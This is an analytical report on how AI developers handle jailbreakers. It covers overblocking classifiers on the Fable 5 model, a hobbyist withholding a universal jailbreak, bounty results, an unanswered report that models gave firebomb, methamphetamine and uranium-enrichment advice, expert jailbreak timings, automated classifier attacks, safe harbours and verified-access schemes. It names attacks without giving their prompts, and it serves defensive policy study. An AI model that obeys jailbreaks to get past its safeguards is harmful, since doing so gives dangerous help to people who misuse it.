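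On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work. A separate verification programme offers some of them looser safeguards on other models.

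The 85% figure suggests that most of the blocked biology requests had been harmless, as users had complained. It doesn't show how well the new classifier catches dangerous requests. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on them, but the announcement gives no rate.

Reactance theory suggests that loosening strict limits should annoy people less than tightening loose ones. Biology users had strict limits from the start, so they had no freedom to lose. Programmers had the opposite experience in July, when Fable 5 came back with a filter that interrupted their normal work more often than before.

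### The November pause

Anthropic loosened its filters further in the autumn. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and the company said its safeguards were as strong as its predecessor's, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Three weeks later, Anthropic stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this on 30 November, along with a delay in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reported the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's measures as first steps towards rules that Amodei wants legislators to adopt for the whole industry.

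In June, Anthropic had released a model early and made up for an imprecise filter by blocking too much. With the pause, it chose to wait for the filter instead. Waiting spares users false positives but leaves them without a new model, even for subjects that carry no special risk. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, so the pause concerns when to release models to the public, not whether to build them.

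### Why a jailbreaker might stay silent

On 24 July, Pliny reportedly said they had a universal jailbreak but, unusually, would not publish it because they feared it would lead to further bans on models. No established news outlet seems to have covered the decision, and outsiders can't test a jailbreak they haven't seen, so the evidence for both the jailbreak and the motive is Pliny's own statement.

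If the account is accurate, it is a striking change for someone who publishes most jailbreaks and turned down a bounty partly because the data would stay secret. Pliny seems to have held back out of concern that everyone would lose access to a model, not out of greater respect for safeguards. That is closer to deterrence than to legitimacy, though it is an odd form of deterrence because the penalty would fall on the developer and its users. It works only on jailbreakers who care about them, and criminals with private jailbreaks have no reason to publish them anyway.

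Pliny had some reason for the fear. 0DIN (2026), which makes a scanner for known jailbreaks, blamed the June suspension on Pliny's viral post. The more detailed accounts by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan attribute it to Amazon's report, and Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak. But the model disappeared within days of Pliny's announcement, so Pliny could easily have concluded that publicity was dangerous.

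Keeping a jailbreak secret is not clearly safer than publishing it. Secrecy keeps the technique from criminals who copy what hobbyists post, but unless Pliny told the developer privately, it also leaves the flaw unfixed. The threat of a ban could thus lead well-meaning jailbreakers to hide the flaws they find, as a criminal would. It could also discourage professional testers. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, and some were sorry that they never got to use Fable 5. But the threat might make publishing a jailbreak more attractive to people who want a model withdrawn, such as competitors or opponents of AI.

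Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can report jailbreaks privately. Whether that changes what people do will depend partly on what they expect to happen after they report one. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate before releasing a model. His warning was aimed at developers, but jailbreakers may also consider it when deciding whether to report.

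### Attempts that nobody has counted

Fable 5 was harder to jailbreak than earlier models. When 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three Anthropic models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. These figures measure how often old techniques succeed, not how many people try to jailbreak models or how hard they try.

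No published count shows whether Fable 5's stricter filters led to more or fewer jailbreak attempts. Anthropic could look for a change after the new classifier arrived on 1 July, but it would have little earlier data for comparison because Fable 5 had been public for only a few days before the suspension. Publicity from the dispute also probably attracted people who wanted to test the model's safeguards. The biology update would be easier to study because it changed the filter on one subject while the model stayed available. If overblocking provokes jailbreaking, jailbreak attempts on biology should have fallen relative to those on cybersecurity after 7 August. Reviewers would have to separate these attempts from honest rewording by people whose harmless questions the old filter had blocked, since such rewording would have fallen in any case.

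## Bounties, research protection and verified access

Companies can rarely tell why someone is jailbreaking a model, but they can make offers that appeal to some jailbreakers and are of little use to criminals. A bounty suits people who want money or credit for what they find. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may want a promise that the company won't ban or sue them, and professionals whose work the safeguards block may want a less restricted model.

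### How bounties work

A bounty programme pays people for reporting flaws privately. Software companies have run such programmes for decades, but jailbreaks don't fit them well. When OpenAI opened its general bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks because they aren't separate bugs that an engineer can fix directly. It paid up to $20,000 for ordinary security flaws and later raised the maximum to $100,000.

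Bounties for jailbreaks usually require much more than one bad answer. An early Anthropic programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got a model to answer ten forbidden questions. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody got more than five answers. Anthropic then tested its classifiers against 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a language model. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them.

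The version that people attacked in the bounty refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, which makes the result less impressive. In February 2025, Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and challenged the public to get past eight levels. It counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000, or about $15 for each hour that all participants worked.

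Rewards have since risen. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak in May 2025. That summer OpenAI offered the same amount to the first person who could get ChatGPT's agent, and later GPT-5, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks with a single jailbreak. Someone who needed several jailbreaks could win $10,000. OpenAI chose participants from applicants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. It doesn't seem to have published how many people took part or whether anyone won.

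Anthropic ran a bounty before launching Fable 5. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to HEAL Security. After the launch, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for security researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. In the same announcement, Anthropic introduced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would start work on a fix as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The announcement doesn't mention any payment.

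The HackerOne programme covers only part of what jailbreakers do. It doesn't mention jailbreaks on biology or other subjects, and Anthropic says that getting Claude to reveal its system prompt is out of scope because it publishes those prompts itself. People who report jailbreaks may also find it hard to predict which findings will count. When Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help, which is a stricter test than the definition it published a few weeks later.

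### Do bounties change what people do?

Bounties produce useful reports. The public challenge, for example, gave Anthropic a universal jailbreak to study before it relied on the classifiers in a product. But these results don't show that bounties led anyone to report a jailbreak they would otherwise have posted online, which is the change that matters here. Many participants may have been professional testers who would never have published a working jailbreak, or people who wouldn't have looked for one without the prize.

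To measure how bounties affect public jailbreaks, a company could offer a bounty on one subject but not another, then compare how many new jailbreaks for each appear in public. No company seems to have published such a comparison.

Participants in the early interviews wanted credit and jobs as well as fun, and a bounty can offer all three. A confidential programme gives winners less credit because they can't show anyone the winning prompt. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score if the reporter keeps it confidential. The company hasn't said it will use the scale to set payments, but if it did, people would earn less for keeping quiet.

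Bounties may pay enough to tempt some criminals. Kriminal.ai, which resells access to Grok, claims 2,300 users. If a tenth of them pay for its cheapest plan, at $12.99 a month, the operators take in about $3,000 a month before costs, and a $25,000 bounty would equal about eight months of sales. But the operators don't need a universal jailbreak for the most heavily guarded subjects, so any jailbreak they have probably wouldn't qualify. They would also have to identify themselves to get paid, and could expect to lose their access to the model.

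### Why some jailbreakers decline

Pliny, who sat out Anthropic's public challenge, objected to secret data and also had practical complaints. The notes to the Latent Space interview mention interface bugs, failures by the software that judged the answers, and rules that changed during the challenge. These problems matter when software decides who gets paid, but they are fairly easy to fix with stable rules and a person to review disputed results.

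Pliny's demand that Anthropic publish the data is harder to meet. Participants in a challenge write thousands of prompts, and the company can train its safeguards on all of them, including those from people who win nothing. If the prompts stay secret, outside researchers can't study them and other developers can't check whether their own models have the same weakness. BT6, the group Pliny helps lead, has turned down paid work from companies for these reasons.

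Companies have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A successful entry in a bounty on biological weapons contains a working jailbreak and possibly dangerous answers. Publishing the jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help attackers, and publishing the answers could be harmful even afterwards. But these risks don't justify keeping everything secret. A company could release failed prompts, publish successful entries without the dangerous answers, or describe the technique once it no longer works.

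OpenAI accepted more open terms in August 2025, when it offered $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and planned to publish a dataset based on the confirmed findings. The contest concerned behaviour such as deception and cheating on tasks rather than help with weapons, so the findings were safer to share. This suggests that companies could run open programmes for safer subjects and closed ones for more dangerous subjects. Jailbreakers who object to secrecy could then contribute to the open programmes.

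### A complaint about unanswered reports

Someone who agrees to report privately also expects the company to respond. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (5 December 2026) described a security researcher's complaint that the company had not answered his reports. The researcher had worked with the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and found seven ways to jailbreak language models. The models gave him instructions for making firebombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant.

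Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven. The researcher says he told Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic went public in November, he tried one of them again and found that exactly the same prompts worked.

The researcher appears to be Dave Kuszmar. The Greek article links to a piece in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, and AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* summarises that piece as an account of Kuszmar's findings. According to the summary, the techniques worked on nearly all the major models, and Kuszmar wants companies to slow deployment and be more open.

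The jailbreak he retested, called Inception, has been public since at least April 2025, when CERT/CC described it in a notice. CERT/CC, a centre at the same institute, passes reports of flaws from the people who find them to the companies affected. The notice listed products from eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. One report to CERT/CC can therefore reach several developers at once, while a report to a single company's bounty programme normally reaches only that company.

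The researcher's account is the only evidence for the complaint, and part of it could have innocent explanations. "Resolved" may have meant only that someone had closed the report. Anthropic has also released many models since April 2025, and a fix for one need not carry over to the next. The company may regard some of the answers as information that anyone can look up, the reason it gave for dismissing much of what Pliny got from Fable 5. Answers about uranium enrichment are more serious, but how serious depends on how much detail they contain.

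Even so, a company that wants private reports can't ignore them. Software researchers usually set a deadline after which they will publish, normally 45 days at CERT/CC. The deadline pressures the company to act and assures the researcher that the work will become public. A jailbreaker who reports a flaw, hears nothing and finds it still open a year later has little reason to report the next one privately.

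### An illustration of what private reporting can achieve

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much a bounty might help if it did change people's behaviour. Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that hobbyists make 2,000 attempts a week and criminals make 200. Over 52 weeks, hobbyists would find 10.4 jailbreaks on average and criminals 1.04.

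Hobbyists publish their jailbreaks, so the developer notices and fixes them after two weeks. Criminals keep theirs secret, and these stay open for 20 weeks. A group's exposure is the number of jailbreaks it finds multiplied by the weeks that each stays open:

*exposure = attempts per year × chance of success × weeks open*

This gives 20.8 weeks for each group, or 41.6 in total. The calculation ignores overlap, so two jailbreaks open during the same week count as two weeks.

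Suppose a bounty persuades hobbyists to report half of their finds privately, and nobody uses these before the developer fixes them. The hobbyists' exposure falls to 10.4 weeks while the criminals' stays at 20.8, so total exposure falls by a quarter.

That result depends heavily on how long secret jailbreaks last. The table changes this one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Weeks a secret jailbreak stays open | Criminals' exposure | Total before the bounty | Total after the bounty | Reduction |
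|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.2 | 25.0 | 14.6 | 42% |
| 20 | 20.8 | 41.6 | 31.2 | 25% |
| 40 | 41.6 | 62.4 | 52.0 | 17% |

The bounty removes 10.4 weeks of exposure in every row. If the developer's monitoring catches secret jailbreaks within a month, hobbyists cause most of the remaining exposure and a bounty is well worth having. If secret jailbreaks last for most of a year, better monitoring would help more, because cutting their lifetime from 40 weeks to 20 would remove twice as much exposure as the bounty does.

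The harm from a week of exposure also varies. Anyone, including criminals, can use a published jailbreak, whereas a secret one may serve a single gang or all the customers of a service like Kriminal. The calculation assumes that hobbyists and criminals find different jailbreaks. If they often find the same ones, a hobbyist's private report would sometimes lead to a fix for a jailbreak that criminals were using, and the bounty would do more good than the table shows.

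Bounties could also do less good, because prizes encourage people to try. If the bounty doubled hobbyists' attempts and they still published half of what they found, their exposure would return to 20.8 weeks.

### How long testers need to break current models

The 1 in 10,000 chance is made up, and nobody has published a real figure for the general public. The best substitute is the time expert testers need to break a model's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, but the work had become much slower. Its testers needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later.

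That is an increase of roughly forty times. If the chance of success in the illustration fell by the same factor and people tried no harder than before, each group's exposure would drop from 20.8 weeks to about half a week. No plausible bounty could reduce exposure that much, and unlike a bounty, a stronger safeguard also works on criminals. However, AISI measured two particular models on the subject that developers guard most closely, so jailbreaks for fraud or fake sexual images may not have become forty times harder to find.

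In April 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. An earlier jailbreak took seven hours, but the two tests covered different subjects and different companies' defences, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards were getting weaker. In February, AISI had shown in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that software could find universal jailbreaks of some leading classifiers without human help. The software needed hundreds of thousands of queries and set off the classifiers many times, so a company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests would have a good chance of noticing.

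AISI's testers succeeded in hours, while the 183 people in Anthropic's bounty failed in 3,000, partly because the bounty's prototype was unusually strict. Hours are also a poor measure when skill varies so much. Government testers work full time on such problems, often get information from the developer that outsiders lack, and needn't worry that the company will ban them halfway through. A criminal may have the skill but none of the other advantages. The time an expert takes is therefore closer to the minimum an outsider would need than to the average.

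### Protection for researchers

Independent researchers risk being banned because they can't test a safeguard without breaking the rules against getting past it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of use, and the way companies enforce them, discourage good-faith research. It proposes a safe harbor for this research, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

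The proposal combines a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws, with a technical one, in which it promises not to suspend their accounts for the same work. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted outsiders, such as universities, help decide who counts as a researcher, since a company deciding alone could choose its own critics. They also suggested that companies offer a transparent appeal to people whose accounts they suspend.

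A case from around that time shows why the second part matters. The artist Reid Southen was testing whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney suspended his account, and then the new ones he opened. A promise not to sue would not have helped him, because the suspensions interrupted his work without a lawsuit.

Companies have adopted the legal part of the proposal more readily. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. Under promises like this, the company usually judges whether someone acted in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but it is uncertain whether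 the policy covers testing a chatbot for racist answers.

A technical safe harbour is harder to grant because banning accounts is one of the few ways a company can act against criminals, who would claim to be researchers if that prevented a ban. The proposal avoids this problem by judging conduct. A company can check whether someone reported what they found, kept dangerous answers private and stayed away from other people's data, even if it can't check their intentions. But most of these checks happen after the fact, and an automated system has to handle an account with a hundred blocked requests in an hour before any report arrives. Registering researchers in advance would therefore work better for intensive testing.

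*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws and a way to pass them to every developer affected. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight companies' products, which is a good argument for sharing reports this way.

No one has directly measured whether safe harbours work. One could count independent studies of each company's models before and after it offered one, but a new model or a burst of publicity could easily change the number too. A safe harbour is unlikely to affect most hobbyists, who may never have read the terms of use. Its conditions would probably exclude someone like Pliny, who publishes jailbreaks before the flaws are fixed.

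### Verified access

Some people jailbreak a model because it refuses to help with their jobs. A company can make these jailbreaks unnecessary instead of rewarding or protecting them. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, and the company decides which one a customer can use by checking the customer rather than the prompt.

In its list of what Fable 5's classifiers block, Anthropic explains that requests from penetration testers, red teams and bug-bounty hunters, who break into systems with the owner's permission, look the same as an attacker's. So do requests for security checks on factory control systems, phone networks and payment systems. Whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, neither of which is visible in the prompt. Anthropic says it expects to block these requests until it can better limit access to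 "known good actors". Professional bug hunters therefore can't use Fable 5 for much of their work, although Anthropic does ask them to look for jailbreaks in the model.

In biology, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biological work. Anthropic said in August that it wanted to open Fable 5 to professional biologists through similar schemes. One of its examples shows why a prompt alone isn't enough to judge a request. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, so a request about those components could come from a drug developer or from someone planning to poison a person.

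OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for cyber defenders, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can request access for a whole team. By April, OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed most requests for exploits under the defenders' settings and hardly any under the standard ones.

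So verified access removes refusals for the people who get it. It presumably reduces jailbreaking among them too, since a tester whose request succeeds has no need to disguise it. But neither company has published a count of jailbreak attempts by the same users before and after verification, which would be fairly simple to produce. Microsoft could open the Xbox's developer mode to nearly everyone, but expanding verified access to a model is riskier because a thief with a defender's password can use it to get the same exploits the defender could.

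### Who is left out

Verification favours people with employers, credentials and a willingness to be identified. Many jailbreakers lack at least one of these. The experts interviewed in early 2023 came from many occupations, and not all of them wanted to be named. Pliny and John V use pseudonyms, and Latent Space altered their voices for the podcast. A scheme that requires a passport or a company email address would exclude people who are very good at finding flaws.

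Access can also depend on where an organisation is based. When the US government relaxed its order in June 2026, Anthropic could at first restore Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, while it negotiated access for its other American and foreign partners. A hospital in Kenya needs to find security flaws in its software as much as one in Ohio does, and probably has fewer people to do it.

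Verified access poses a further problem for small organisations, because people who don't call themselves security professionals do much of the defensive work. Moussouris, quoted by Willison, says that a model can't lose the ability to find flaws without getting worse at fixing them. If she is right, a company that reserves this ability for verified users also makes the public version less useful to volunteers who maintain free software. Those volunteers may not think of applying for access, or may not qualify.

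People whom a verification scheme turns away might resent the safeguards more than before, because they now know that the company considers the same request acceptable from somebody else. Tyler's research suggests that clear criteria, a reason for each rejection and a chance to appeal would help. Companies could also accept evidence other than a job title, such as a record of reporting flaws responsibly. Hobbyists could then earn access through the bounty programme, which would reward the behaviour that companies want.

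### Stolen and resold access

Verified accounts appeal to criminals because they make a jailbreak unnecessary. Criminals already trade ordinary accounts, such as the $80 subscriptions that Dupont and colleagues found, but the model still applies all its usual refusals to those. It refuses fewer requests from verified accounts, so they should sell for more and attract more skilled thieves.

A criminal can get verified access by applying with forged or stolen documents, stealing a verified user's password, or paying an employee of an approved company to share access. Identity checks are least effective against the last method, because the employee really is who they claim to be. Whole organisations can pose a similar problem. Anthropic's trouble over the foreign telecommunications firm that had access to Mythos was about the firm's suspected ties rather than its identity.

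Verification also tells the company whose account it is, so a banned user loses more than the $80 price of a replacement account. Because there are far fewer verified users than ordinary ones, it is practical for the company to watch them closely and ask about unusual work. The company can also limit what each user gets. A hospital's security team needs help with the hospital's own systems, and the company would have reason to call if the team suddenly asked about power stations.

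How well this works in practice is unknown, because no company has published how many verified accounts criminals have stolen, bought or obtained by fraud. The illustration above leaves out such accounts because using one doesn't require a jailbreak. A stolen account used for 20 weeks before the company noticed would add about as much exposure as all the criminals' jailbreaks in that example.
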